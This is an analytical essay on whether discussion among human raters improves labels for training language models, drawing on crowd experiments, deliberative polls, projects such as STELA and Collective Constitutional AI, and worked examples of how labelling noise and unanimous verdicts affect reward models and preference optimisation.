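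Even if the three do talk, the odds favour the shared points. If each rater mentions any given point with probability 0.3, the chance that someone brings up a point known to all three is

1 − (1 − 0.3)³ = 0.66

A bug that only one rater has noticed has a 0.3 chance of coming up in the discussion, so the chance that all three bugs come up is 0.3³, or less than 3%. Asking raters to write down everything they have noticed before they talk would largely solve this. According to *Improving deliberation*, a guide to group decision-making, a 1995 study by Stasser and colleagues found that giving members distinct roles, such as expert on a particular subject, also helps. One rater could check the code and another the explanation.

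A group can also dilute the judgement of its best member. The same guide describes an experiment by Sniezek and Henry in which groups of five students forecast a shop's sales. Groups that discussed the forecast until they agreed had an error only 0.8% lower than that of the average of their initial estimates. Groups that chose one member to answer for them reduced the error by 7.5%. But the chosen members moved their estimates towards the group's average after the discussion, which made the estimates less accurate. The best members' own estimates would have reduced the error by 11.6%.

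Sales forecasts have no equivalent of the rule about national office, so the student with the best estimate couldn't prove it was the best, and the others had no more reason to follow her than to follow anyone else. Discussion is more likely to favour the right answer when people can recognise it once somebody explains it.

Discussion may also come too late to add anything. That may be why it didn't help participants in Carro and colleagues' experiment, who had already read three rounds of AI arguments on both sides. The researchers also combined the answers people gave after the debate, without any discussion. A majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by each person's confidence was right 65.3% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 62.2% accuracy of people who had talked, which measures individuals rather than groups, but they give no sign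 that discussion helped.

### Many small groups

Navajas and colleagues tested discussion on an audience of 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires. Everyone had 20 seconds to estimate each of eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight again individually.

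The average of four group verdicts had an error 49% smaller than the average initial estimate of 1,400 people. A second chance to think can't explain this, because averages improved by less than 3% on questions that nobody had discussed. But one or two verdicts were no better than the averages of five or ten people who had not talked.

The explanation lies in two kinds of error. Some people guess too high and others too low, and these errors cancel out in a large crowd. A bias that most people share doesn't cancel out. If the estimates are independent, the expected squared error of their average is

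bias² + variance / number of estimates

The number of estimates affects the variance of their average but not its bias. In Buenos Aires, the groups' verdicts were less biased than the average of their members' initial estimates. Estimates within each group also moved closer together, as in the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, but the groups moved further apart from one another, so averaging across groups still cancelled out much of the error.

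Suppose that individuals guess 20 metres too high on average, with a standard deviation of 40, while group verdicts are 10 metres too high, with a standard deviation of 30. The expected squared errors are then:

| Number of groups | People | Average of group verdicts | Average of separate estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1,000 | 720 |
| 2 | 10 | 550 | 560 |
| 4 | 20 | 325 | 480 |
| 280 | 1,400 | 103 | 401 |

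These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern that Navajas and colleagues found. One verdict varies too much to be trusted by itself, but four verdicts together are more accurate than a crowd of any size, because adding people to the crowd doesn't remove its bias.

In a repeat of the experiment, 100 students in a laboratory mostly said they had exchanged arguments. On average, they rated this description 7.7 out of 10, and they rated "We averaged our estimates" between 3.5 and 5.0, depending on the question. People may describe their own decision-making too favourably, but the groups' verdicts were also more accurate than the results of all seven simple formulas the researchers tried for combining the initial estimates, such as taking the median or following the most confident member.

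Lorenz and Navajas can both be right because their experiments differed. Lorenz's participants saw numbers without reasons, while Navajas's exchanged reasons in groups that could not influence one another.

How an organiser counts the revotes also matters. In Buenos Aires, averages of the revised individual estimates were, overall, more accurate than averages of the group verdicts. Taking each estimate from a different group reduced the error by a further 26% on average. If the revotes of five people in the same group have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average is (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5, or 60% of the variance of one estimate. With five people from separate groups, it would be 20%. This gain is smaller than it looks, because getting five revotes from separate groups of five takes 25 people.

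A comparison has only two possible answers, so one group's overestimate can't offset another's underestimate. Separate groups can still help if discussion makes the right answer more common than the wrong one. If discussion raised individual accuracy on a misleading item from 40% to 60%, the majority of seven revotes, each from a different group, would be right 71% of the time, compared with 29% for the majority of seven single ratings. If all seven people were in one conversation, the result would depend on how that conversation went.

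### Safeguards

Raters should vote and write down their reasons and anything they have noticed before they see anyone else's answer, so that they can't copy each other. Voting first adds little work, since raters have to read the item anyway. It records how opinion was divided before the discussion, and it lets the organiser compare the result of the discussion with a majority vote of the same people.

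An organiser who wants several independent opinions on an item should keep the groups separate, so that one persuasive rater can't sway them all. Cicero's workers met one partner after another, which let a good argument reach everyone quickly, but a bad argument could have spread the same way.

The revote should be private. Schaekermann and colleagues hid the revised answers until everyone in the group had submitted one, so nobody could wait to see how the others voted. They also promised a bonus for cases that every member answered correctly, which gives an unsure dissenter a reason to go along with a majority that seems likely to be right. Ho and Yin avoided this by basing each worker's bonus only on that worker's own final answer.

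Organisers can also keep the exchange anonymous and in writing. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War, people submit estimates and reasons without meeting, read each other's, and revise their own over several rounds. *Improving deliberation* cites a review by Rowe and Wright (2001) in which Delphi groups did better than simple averages of separate opinions in 12 of 14 studies. The guide is less positive about appointing a devil's advocate, since people may discount objections from someone who doesn't believe them. Pairing raters who really disagree, as Cicero did, avoids that problem.

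Confidence is useful if raters report it privately. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who had read a debate answered correctly 61.3% of the time overall, but 74.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Spoken confidence is riskier because it can sway the other raters. The students in the laboratory rated the statement "We followed the individuals who verbally expressed higher confidence during the debate" above 6 out of 10 on average.

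Finally, the organiser should record who changed an answer, in which direction and why. A rise of 2 percentage points in accuracy on 1,000 revotes could come from 30 changes from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong, or from 220 and 200. In the second case, the arguments are changing people's answers almost at random, and accuracy on a different batch could easily fall. The organiser can also use items with reference labels to estimate s and t, by counting how often lone dissenters win when they are right and when they are wrong, and then use the formula above to work out how hard a question has to be before discussion is worthwhile.

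### How close these tasks come to judging model outputs

None of these experiments measured whether discussion helps people choose the better of two responses from a language model. Carro and colleagues came closest, because their participants judged claims that AI models were arguing about. The other tasks resemble parts of a rater's work to different degrees:

| Judgement of a model's response | Closest task in the experiments | What one rater can show another |
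|---|---|---|
| Does it break a written rule? | Applying the guidelines on where someone lived | The rule and the words that break it |
| Is a factual claim accurate? | Judging the claims in an AI debate | A source, if one of them has it |
| Does the code work? | Transcribing speech or a licence plate, but only loosely | The faulty line, or a test that fails |
| Is it funny, or pleasant to read? | Judging sarcasm, but only loosely | An interpretation |

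Checking model outputs for rule violations is the closest match to MicroTalk's task. The raters who checked DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow against its rules had a short text and a written standard, as MicroTalk's workers did, and one rater could have noticed a phrase that the others missed. However, chats are longer than single sentences, and Sparrow's rules leave more room for interpretation than a rule about national office.

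The evidence on discussing factual claims is mixed. Discussion made workers more accurate when everything they needed was in the sentence and the guidelines, but not when they had already read a debate on an unfamiliar scientific topic. If nobody in the group knows whether a medication dose is safe, looking it up will help more than discussing it. Code may suit discussion better, since a rater who suspects a bug can often prove it by running the program, but a group is unnecessary if an automatic test can find the same bug.

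When raters judge which response is better overall, they mix questions that have a right answer, such as whether a response contains a factual error or breaks a rule, with matters of taste. A developer could have raters discuss the questions that have a right answer and then ask each rater separately which response is better.

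## Having groups discuss questions of value

Raters who agree about how animals react to being hit may still disagree about whether a chatbot should explain ways of hitting them. The second question has no reference label, so researchers can't judge a discussion of it by counting right answers. They can still check whether the participants resembled the population they spoke for, whether they had heard the main arguments before deciding, and whether the result shows how many of them disagreed. Most of the evidence on such discussions comes from polls on public policy, but a few projects have used discussion or public voting to decide how chatbots should behave.

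### The deliberative poll

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s because many answers to ordinary polls are non-attitudes, given by people with no real opinion. He says in the Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why deliberative polling?* that his method shows what people would think "under good conditions for thinking about the issue".

He was writing about a South Korean poll, which is a good example of the procedure. In 2017, the country's new president, Moon Jae-in, halted work on two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, that were more than a quarter built. The decision met with protests, and he agreed to consult the public. Participedia, an online collection of case studies in public participation, describes the steps:

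1. The organising committee surveyed a random sample of 20,000 people, balanced by region, gender and age. This gave it a record of opinion before anyone had received information.
2. It drew 500 participants at random from the 5,981 people who were willing to take part. The draw was balanced by gender, age and opinion on the reactors.
3. Participants received a 70-page book. Supporters and opponents of the reactors each wrote a chapter, and half of the copies had these two chapters in reverse order. Experts checked the numbers in them but not the other arguments. There were also 11 online lectures, and experts from both sides answered questions.
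4. In October, 471 participants met for three days. They heard presentations from both sides in each of four sessions, and then talked for an hour in groups of nine or ten with a moderator.
5. Each group wrote one question for each side. An expert had two minutes to answer, the other side had two minutes to respond, and the expert had one more minute to reply.
6. Participants answered a final survey. The groups did not have to agree on anything.

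Jung (2017) reported the result in *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*. The committee could only make a recommendation, but Moon accepted it and construction resumed.

It is hard to check whether a group's conclusions show what the public would think after the same process, because the rest of the public never goes through it. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) points out that these conclusions represent a hypothetical public will, not the actual one. Accepting them requires believing that the participants would respond to arguments as other citizens would, and that a different but equally fair briefing would have led to similar conclusions.

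The Korean organisers tried to meet the first of these conditions by matching participants to the larger sample on opinions, age and gender. But all the participants came from the 30% who had volunteered. People who are willing to spend a month studying nuclear power may be unusually open to argument or unusually stubborn, and matching their initial opinions can't correct for that.

Testing the other condition would require repeating the poll with different material. The closest to a repetition is a deliberative poll on nuclear power that the Japanese government held in 2012, a year after the Fukushima disaster. Matsui (2020) reports that support for abolishing nuclear power increased significantly. This doesn't contradict the Korean result, since the Japanese poll was about energy goals for 2030 rather than two half-built reactors. 53.2% of the Korean participants also wanted their country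 to use less nuclear power in the long run.

### Which step moved opinion in South Korea

The Korean organisers added a survey between the briefing and the final vote, which makes it possible to look at the two stages separately. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, give the results for participants who had chosen a side:

| Time of survey | Share in favour of resuming construction |
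|---|---|
| Before receiving information | 57.0% |
| After the presentations and study materials | 59.3% |
| After the three-day meeting | 59.2% |

On this measure, information had a small effect and the meeting had none. But the table leaves out the undecided. Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019), in *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation on Shin-Gori*, count about 130 undecided participants before the meeting and about 13 after it. Combining the two sources gives approximate numbers of people:

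| | Resume | Halt | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the meeting | 202 | 139 | 130 |
| After the meeting | 271 | 187 | 13 |
| Change | +69 | +48 | −117 |

So the meeting did have a large effect. Support for resuming construction rose from 43% to 58% of all participants, and support for halting it rose from 30% to 40%. The ratio between the two sides barely changed because the newly decided participants split in nearly the same proportion as those who had already decided.

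The head of the committee said participants became "increasingly convinced" that construction should resume, and Kim and colleagues, who work at a graduate school for the nuclear industry, write that undecided participants turned in favour of resuming. Both descriptions fit the first column, but opponents of the reactors could have used the second to make the same claims for their side.

These are net changes, so the table would look the same if 20 people had switched from each side to the other. The committee's head also said that many participants in their twenties and thirties had changed their views, so there may have been movement within age groups that the totals don't show.

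Conversation also can't explain everything that happened at the meeting, because the meeting included presentations and expert answers. The reactors had been in the news for months, and in the New Haven experiment, discussion changed opinion less on the familiar topic.

The discussions may also have been too short to work. Many participants complained about the lack of time, according to Participedia. In a group of nine or ten, each person could speak for six or seven minutes in an hour, and the groups spent part of that hour drafting questions for the experts.

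### Whether groups become more extreme

A common objection to group discussion is that it pushes people towards extremes. In group polarisation, people who already lean the same way talk to one another and end up with a stronger version of their original view. One explanation is that most of the arguments they hear support the side they already favour. Another is that they adjust their opinions to be seen as good members of the group.

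The Korean numbers allow a rough test for polarisation. If each participant had a 59.3% chance of favouring the reactors, about 72% of random groups of nine would have started with a majority in favour. If everyone had then adopted their group's majority view, support would have risen from 59% to about 72%. Support stayed at 59%, which rules out polarisation that strong, but not a weaker effect or one that other changes offset.

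*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) provides broader evidence from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Participants used a 0 to 10 scale to rate proposals on topics including taxes, energy, voting systems and chatbots. After deliberation, the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by an average of 0.31 points, and the spread of opinions (their standard deviation) fell by 0.13.

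This is good evidence that deliberative polls don't usually drive the parties further apart. It is weaker evidence about what happens inside each small group. Three people who rate a proposal 6, 7 and 8 could all end up at 9, which would be a clear case of group polarisation even though the spread shrank. To detect it, researchers would have to check whether each group moved further in the direction it already leaned.

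Hewitt and colleagues also had 4,088 people chat with a language model, most about proposals from the same polls and the rest about travel. People who discussed the proposals tended to change their opinions in the same direction as the poll participants. But their opinions became slightly more spread out, and the gap between the parties didn't shrink. Perhaps people need to meet their opponents before they move closer to them. But the chats lasted ten minutes on average and involved different people in a different year, so the comparison can't establish that.

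Deliberative polls have two protections against polarisation. Random assignment makes it unlikely that everyone in a group starts on the same side, and the briefing supplies arguments that a one-sided group might not think of. A developer that puts its existing raters into groups gets the first protection only if those raters hold different views. If they were all hired partly for agreeing with the developer, as OpenAI's were for InstructGPT, assigning them to groups at random won't help much.

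### The Community Forums on chatbots

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has held deliberative polls on AI with Meta, called Community Forums. The second took place in October 2023, with 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an attempt to find out what principles should guide how a chatbot deals with its users. The proposals that Hewitt and colleagues took from the American part addressed specific questions, such as how human-like a chatbot should be, which sources it should use, whose perspectives it should present, and how far it should adapt to each user.

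The third forum, in October 2024, was about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user as well as answering questions. About 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey considered 19 proposals. They received background material that listed benefits and drawbacks, and alternated between small-group discussions and sessions where experts answered the groups' questions. Another 1,000 people answered both surveys without deliberating.

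Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary of the third forum, reports which statements gained or lost approval:

| Gained approval | Lost approval |
|---|---|
| AI agents save companies time and resources | People will feel less lonely with AI |
| AI agents help people become more creative | More proactive agents are intrusive |

These are mostly beliefs about what AI does, which participants had just been learning about. Their preferences about how agents should behave were more cautious. They wanted users to choose actively whether an agent remembers their past behaviour, instead of having this switched on by default or being asked only once. They also wanted agents to say what they were doing and to ask clarifying questions before producing something. They were more willing to let an agent help with a personal relationship if the other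 person knew about it.

In several countries, participants also left with a more favourable view of AI's benefits. In Turkey, the share who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%. The comparison group helps rule out the news or the survey itself as the cause of such changes. It can't show whether the briefing was slanted, because everyone who deliberated received the same one.

Whoever organises a deliberative poll sets its agenda. Revel and Pénigaud object that participants can only choose among options somebody else has written. For example, a forum about how an agent should remember its users' behaviour will produce advice on reminders and settings. Participants who would rather companies didn't build such agents have no obvious way to say so unless the organisers include that proposal.

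The Korean poll's organisers asked about long-term policy as well as the two reactors, and learned that most participants wanted less nuclear power. If they had asked only about the reactors, the result would have looked like an endorsement of nuclear power. Critics complained that the government had put pressure on participants by stopping construction before the poll. But participants voted to restart it, so any such pressure didn't decide the outcome.

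Organisers have to choose an agenda, but they can share the choice with people who have different interests. The Korean committee let both camps write their own chapters. A developer could likewise ask its critics to write half of the briefing, and ask participants what the questions leave out.

### STELA

Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind asked participants that in *STELA*, a project on how chatbots should talk to and about minorities. They held discussions with 44 people from four groups that have a history of marginalisation in the United States: women (12), Latino people (9), African Americans (11) and Southeast Asian people (12). Each group had two online sessions, with different people in each session and usually five or six at a time.

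The researchers first asked experts on hate speech against each group for typical themes, such as the suggestion that Latino people are in the country illegally. They then prompted a language model to play both a hostile user and a chatbot that gives in to the user. They picked six to ten conversations for each session from the hundreds this produced, leaving out those that were plainly harmless or very offensive because they wanted cases that people could disagree about.

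Before the session, participants spent about half an hour reading the conversations. They rated how appropriate each one was on a seven-point scale and wrote down their reasons. They then met for 90 minutes with a professional moderator, who asked them to explain their ratings and respond to one another. After discussing each conversation, they rated it again without seeing the others' ratings. In the first session with each group, the moderator also asked which themes were missing, and the researchers used the answers to choose conversations for the second session.

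In one conversation, a user from a rural part of Southeast Asia asks about scholarships for a PhD. The chatbot says the user would probably be eligible, then changes its answer after learning that the user has worked as a software engineer for five years, on the grounds that the user is "no longer considered underprivileged". Participants thought the chatbot was jumping to conclusions and might discourage someone from applying. One participant would have liked it to admit that it couldn't tell and refer the user to someone who could.

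Two researchers turned such comments into rules. If a participant called a response judgemental and mean, the researchers wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. They merged similar rules from different sessions, and outside experts checked whether the wording was faithful to what participants had said. This produced 38 rules.

All four groups wanted the chatbot to give accurate information with sources and to avoid stereotypes, personal opinions and assumptions about the user. Other rules came from only one group. African American participants didn't want the chatbot to infer race from skin colour, and Latino participants objected to the term "illegal aliens".

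Bergman and colleagues compared the list with rules that developers had written for three chatbots: Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. They sorted the rules into ten categories, sometimes putting one rule into several. These categories show the largest differences:

| Share of rules about | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
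| Being helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Being humble, for example by not making assumptions | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Avoiding harm | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Respecting human rights | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |

Participants also used some of these words differently from Sparrow's rules. The rules on helpfulness mostly call for relevant and concise answers, but participants wanted more context. When a chatbot explained that African Americans were under-represented in the technology industry because they had less access to computers and the internet, one participant called the answer "partly correct" but said it ignored the poorer services that states provide to Black schools.

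Some of the differences in the table probably come from the method. The researchers had removed the most offensive conversations, so participants had less reason to propose rules against serious harm. All the conversations touched on the treatment of a minority, which made impartiality an obvious concern. Nobody in the groups mentioned existential risk, which Claude's rules covered, but nothing they read would have brought it to mind. The lists might have been more alike if the developers had started from the same conversations.

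The comparison also can't show what discussion contributed. People who read the conversations alone and wrote down their objections might have produced much the same rules. Participants did this before each session, so their written reasons would make a useful baseline. Bergman and colleagues also collected ratings before and after the discussion, but their article analyses the rules, not the changes in the ratings.

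Those ratings could also have helped address the objection that confident people dominate group discussions, as they seem to have done in the laboratory version of the Buenos Aires experiment. The STELA moderator made sure people took turns, and the anonymous ratings let participants disagree with a forceful speaker without saying so. If ratings had still moved towards the first speaker's initial rating, that would have suggested that the speaker dominated the discussion.

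Private ratings offer less protection when the rules come from what people say aloud. A talkative participant can supply half the rules without persuading anyone, and a quiet participant may say little about most of the conversations when the group has several to discuss in 90 minutes. Giving the written reasons the same weight as the spoken comments would partly correct this.

The final list also doesn't show how many people supported each rule. Bergman and colleagues didn't ask participants to reach a consensus, and they kept rules that only one of the two researchers had noted. This protects unusual concerns, but a rule based on one person's remark looks the same in the list as a rule that everyone wanted. Having the 44 participants vote on the finished rules would have been a simple way to measure support for each one. The list also includes no guidance on which rule should prevail when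 two conflict, for example when a helpful answer could do harm.

### Voting on statements without talking

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot, a list of principles that developers use in training, by voting on rules. The researchers recruited 1,002 adults who were representative of the country by age, gender, income and region, though not necessarily by race (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They left out people who had never heard of generative AI, because such people had given poor answers in trial runs.

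The project used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. Participants saw statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and clicked "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure" for each. After 30 votes, participants could add their own statements. The organisers supplied 21 initial statements, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes.

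The organisers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They also rewrote some unclear ones. They removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, since the model had no way to do so. This is a reasonable technical objection, but it meant that the public never got to express a view on whether such a system would be desirable.

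To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers first used the voting patterns to sort participants into opinion groups. They found two, one nearly twice as large as the other. They then multiplied each group's rate of agreement to get a score that Polis calls group-aware consensus:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Suppose that one group is twice the size of the other, and that 95% of the larger group and 45% of the smaller one agree with a statement. The statement has 78% support overall but a score of only 0.43. A statement with 75% support in both groups scores 0.56 and ranks higher, although fewer people agree with it. The formula therefore prevents the larger group from simply outvoting the smaller one.

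The researchers kept statements that scored about 0.72 or higher, so that their constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's own. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each to pass. Anthropic trained a model on the resulting principles.

Huang and colleagues call Polis a platform for online deliberation, but participants couldn't ask what a statement meant, answer an objection or explain a vote, and they received no briefing on the arguments for each side. Collecting individual votes does have advantages, since nobody can dominate by talking, everyone's vote counts equally, and a thousand people can take part without being online at the same time. But the votes record first reactions to short sentences, much as an ordinary poll would, except that the participants wrote most of the sentences.

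The method also produces a kind of false consensus. In a conversation, a group may appear to agree because the dissenters have given up, whereas on Polis the dissenters can vote as they like but the final list leaves out statements that drew a lot of dissent. In the full record, scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96 and the two opinion groups differed sharply on some statements, but someone who read only the finished constitution would conclude that Americans largely agree on how a chatbot should behave. The researchers answered this objection well by publishing the votes. A developer still has to decide what the model should do about the contested questions, and a constitution built from consensus offers no guidance on them.

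Broad agreement is also easier to reach on vague principles than on specific ones. The Collective Intelligence Project noticed this when it later helped several communities write constitutions with the same voting method. Its *Community Models* reports that people readily agree on ideas like "be fair" but find it much harder to say what they would look like in a chatbot's answers. The paper's best example of a useful rule came from people who had returned to society after long prison sentences. They wanted the chatbot to always recommend legal counsel before contact with a parole officer, which people with no experience of parole would be unlikely to think of.

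Similarly, the STELA participants may have come up with specific rules because they were reacting to actual conversations. If so, part of the apparent benefit of discussion comes from starting with examples, which a developer can also give to people who work alone.

### Individual rankings at OpenAI

OpenAI has collected public feedback on its Model Spec, a document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's earlier post *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with about 1,000 people, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort to turn such feedback into changes. For this later effort, about 1,000 people in 19 countries each considered 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. They ranked four responses to each prompt, explained their choices, and wrote criteria for a good response.

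OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The figure may overstate how much the public agrees with the Spec, because OpenAI had previously trained the model on data about human preferences. Where the Spec was vague, the model could have relied on what people tend to like.

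Researchers and models proposed changes based on the disagreements, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Participants didn't see the final proposals, so nobody checked whether they would have supported them. OpenAI used the public's rankings as evidence when making its own decisions, whereas the Korean participants effectively decided what happened to the reactors.

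OpenAI focused on preferences that most participants shared, but acknowledges that participants' disagreements also matter. It says that more deliberation and expert input are needed before it makes more consequential changes, partly because participants judged each behaviour in isolation. For example, they could rank responses to a request for erotica without considering children's safety or the risk that users become emotionally dependent on the model.

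Someone in the group might have thought of these points and raised them, but a paragraph of background material would include them every time.

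## What the two kinds of judgement do to training and evaluation

A reward model learns from recorded choices, so a discussion affects it only through what the organiser writes down afterwards. One conversation can produce five votes, a single verdict, a percentage or a rule, and training on each would produce a somewhat different model. Researchers who compare models trained on different human judgements have mostly varied who gave the judgements or how they were combined, not whether the judges discussed the outputs with each other.

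### Four ways to record a discussion

Suppose five raters discuss the pet prompt, where response A rejects physical discipline and response B lists methods. Three raters prefer A before the discussion and four prefer it afterwards. The last column of the table gives the difference in scores, or gap, that a Bradley–Terry model would fit to this pair alone.

| Form | What goes into the dataset | Fitted gap |
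|---|---|---|
| Individual revotes | Four choices of A and one of B | 1.39 |
| Group verdict | One choice of A | No finite value |
| Distribution of votes | One comparison marked "80% for A" | 1.39 |
| Written principle | "A good response doesn't explain how to hurt an animal" | Depends on who applies it |

The revotes and the distribution lead to the same gap because the penalty for a distribution is just the average penalty for the votes in it:

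penalty = −0.8 log P(A preferred) − 0.2 log P(B preferred)

Five records influence training more than one does, and counting all five fully gives the group too much weight because the votes come from the same conversation. With the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier, five revotes are worth about 1.7 independent votes, so each should count for about a third of a single rating.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Collective Human Feedback (RLCHF)*, Heitzig proposes an untested method of training on probability distributions over responses. People would assess every candidate response to a prompt, and vodle, a consensus-oriented voting tool, would turn their assessments into a probability for each response. A "collective preference model" would learn from these probabilities and replace the usual reward model.

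A written principle can affect the most judgements, because other raters or a model can apply it to thousands of pairs the group never saw, so a badly worded principle will do more damage than a bad verdict on one pair.

### When discussion removes mistakes

Imagine that 90% of people would prefer response A if they read both responses carefully, but that raters record the wrong choice 20% of the time. The share of recorded choices that favour A is

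0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The Bradley–Terry formula, solved for the gap, gives

gap = log( share for A / share for B )

The gap should be log(0.90/0.10), about 2.2, but the model fits log(0.74/0.26), about 1.05. Other error rates have these effects:

| Wrong choices | Recorded share for A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 5% | 86% | 1.82 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 |
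| 50% | 50% | 0 |

With enough data, the better of two responses is still chosen more often as long as raters are wrong less than half the time. Random mistakes therefore change the gap between the model's scores for the two responses, but not which one scores higher. If the mistakes affect all pairs equally, a developer can partly compensate by lowering β, the constant that controls how far training can move the language model from its starting point. Collecting more single ratings also helps.

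Neither remedy works when most raters make the same mistake. If the wrong response sounds so convincing that 60% of choices are wrong, A's share falls to 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42 and the gap becomes −0.32. The model then scores B above A, and more single ratings would only make this wrong ranking more certain. Discussion could reverse the ranking if one rater notices the mistake and can show it to the others, as in the MicroTalk and Cicero experiments. The benefit to training therefore depends more on whether discussion removes shared mistakes than on how many mistakes it removes.

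### When discussion removes disagreement

Now suppose that nobody is mistaken, and that people split 70 to 30 because they disagree about whether owners may use force. Individual choices would give a gap of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If a group settles on A and the organiser records only a unanimous verdict, no choice of B remains to hold the gap down:

| Gap between A and B | Average penalty, 70/30 split | Average penalty, unanimous verdict |
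|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 1.80 | 0.002 |

With the split, the penalty is lowest when the gap is 0.85 and rises on either side. With the verdict, the penalty keeps falling as the gap widens, so the fitted gap grows without limit unless something else stops it, such as the end of training or the effect of similar pairs where B's kind of answer won. The final gap then depends on these incidental factors, and the 30% who preferred B have no influence on it.

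Direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model, has the same problem. With β = 0.5, a gap of 0.85 corresponds to raising the odds of A against B to 5.4 times their starting value. When the verdict is unanimous, there is no finite value at which training would stop raising the odds.

The distortion is smaller if many separate groups judge the same pair, but it doesn't disappear. Suppose people are randomly split into groups of nine, nobody changes their mind, and each group reports its majority view. About 90% of the groups will choose A, and the fitted gap will be 2.2. A developer who saw only the groups' verdicts couldn't distinguish this population from one in which 90% of people prefer A.

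A majority vote of nine people who never meet has the same effect, because the loss comes from discarding votes rather than from talking. Single ratings avoid this loss in principle. If a developer collects one rating on each of a thousand similar prompts, roughly 300 will favour the minority's kind of answer, and the reward model can learn that opinion is divided. However, Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one response about as strongly on divisive pairs as on pairs where raters agreed.

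A unanimous verdict is sometimes the better label. If the raters who preferred B changed their minds because of new facts, the wider gap is a correction, but if they just gave up, it is an error. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) warns that expert panels which define consensus narrowly as numerical agreement can suppress dissent or misrepresent people who only partly agree. The verdict alone doesn't show whether raters were persuaded or gave up, but an organiser who also keeps the initial votes, the revotes and the reasons can usually tell.

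Developers can also limit the gap without knowing how people voted. With label smoothing, they replace a 100% preference for A with, say, 90%, which caps the gap at 2.2. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that such soft labels significantly improved reward models, and notes that the penalty can then no longer approach zero. Unlike a distribution of votes, ordinary smoothing adds the same uncertainty to every pair, regardless of how much people disagreed.

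### Experiments with wrong labels

Researchers can test how much labelling mistakes matter by adding more of them. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of pairs from four public datasets, and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They conclude that performance is unaffected until 30–40% of the labels are wrong.

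This summary is generous. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The lowest figure came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. If that model's best accuracy was 70%, keeping 79% of it would leave about 55%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Most of the other models held up well.

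Shen and colleagues also found that the probabilities behind the choices moved towards 0.5 as the labels got worse, as the worked example predicts. Accuracy can stay high while the gaps between scores shrink, because it counts only whether the better response gets the higher score. In one case, noise made the probabilities more realistic: flipping 30% of the labels in the UltraFeedback dataset reduced the average difference between how confident the models were and how often they were right from 0.183 to 0.086. The original labels had apparently made the models overconfident.

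Random swaps imitate careless clicks, but real mistakes are more likely on some pairs than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore makes the chance of a wrong label depend on the pair. As the share of wrong labels rose, models trained with direct preference optimisation got rapidly worse both at recognising the preferred response and at writing good ones. Models trained with methods designed to allow for wrong labels were less affected. These experiments used a different training method from those of Shen and colleagues, as well as a different kind of mistake, so they don't show which difference made the models more sensitive to wrong labels.

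The share of wrong labels in real data is much harder to estimate. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of HH-RLHF is noise. Taken literally, this means a response everyone preferred would win only 61% of its comparisons. The 39% estimate is close to the 37% of comparisons on which Anthropic's researchers disagreed with its crowdworkers, but those disagreements include differences of taste.

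Some researchers have let a model decide which labels are wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the labels that a reward model disagreed with, 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in the Reddit summaries. Language models trained on the flipped labels improved more than those trained on the original ones, which *RLTHF* takes as evidence that flipping corrected more labels than it made wrong. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* found that the 20% of pairs with the weakest estimated preference harmed the reward model, and that flipping their labels helped.

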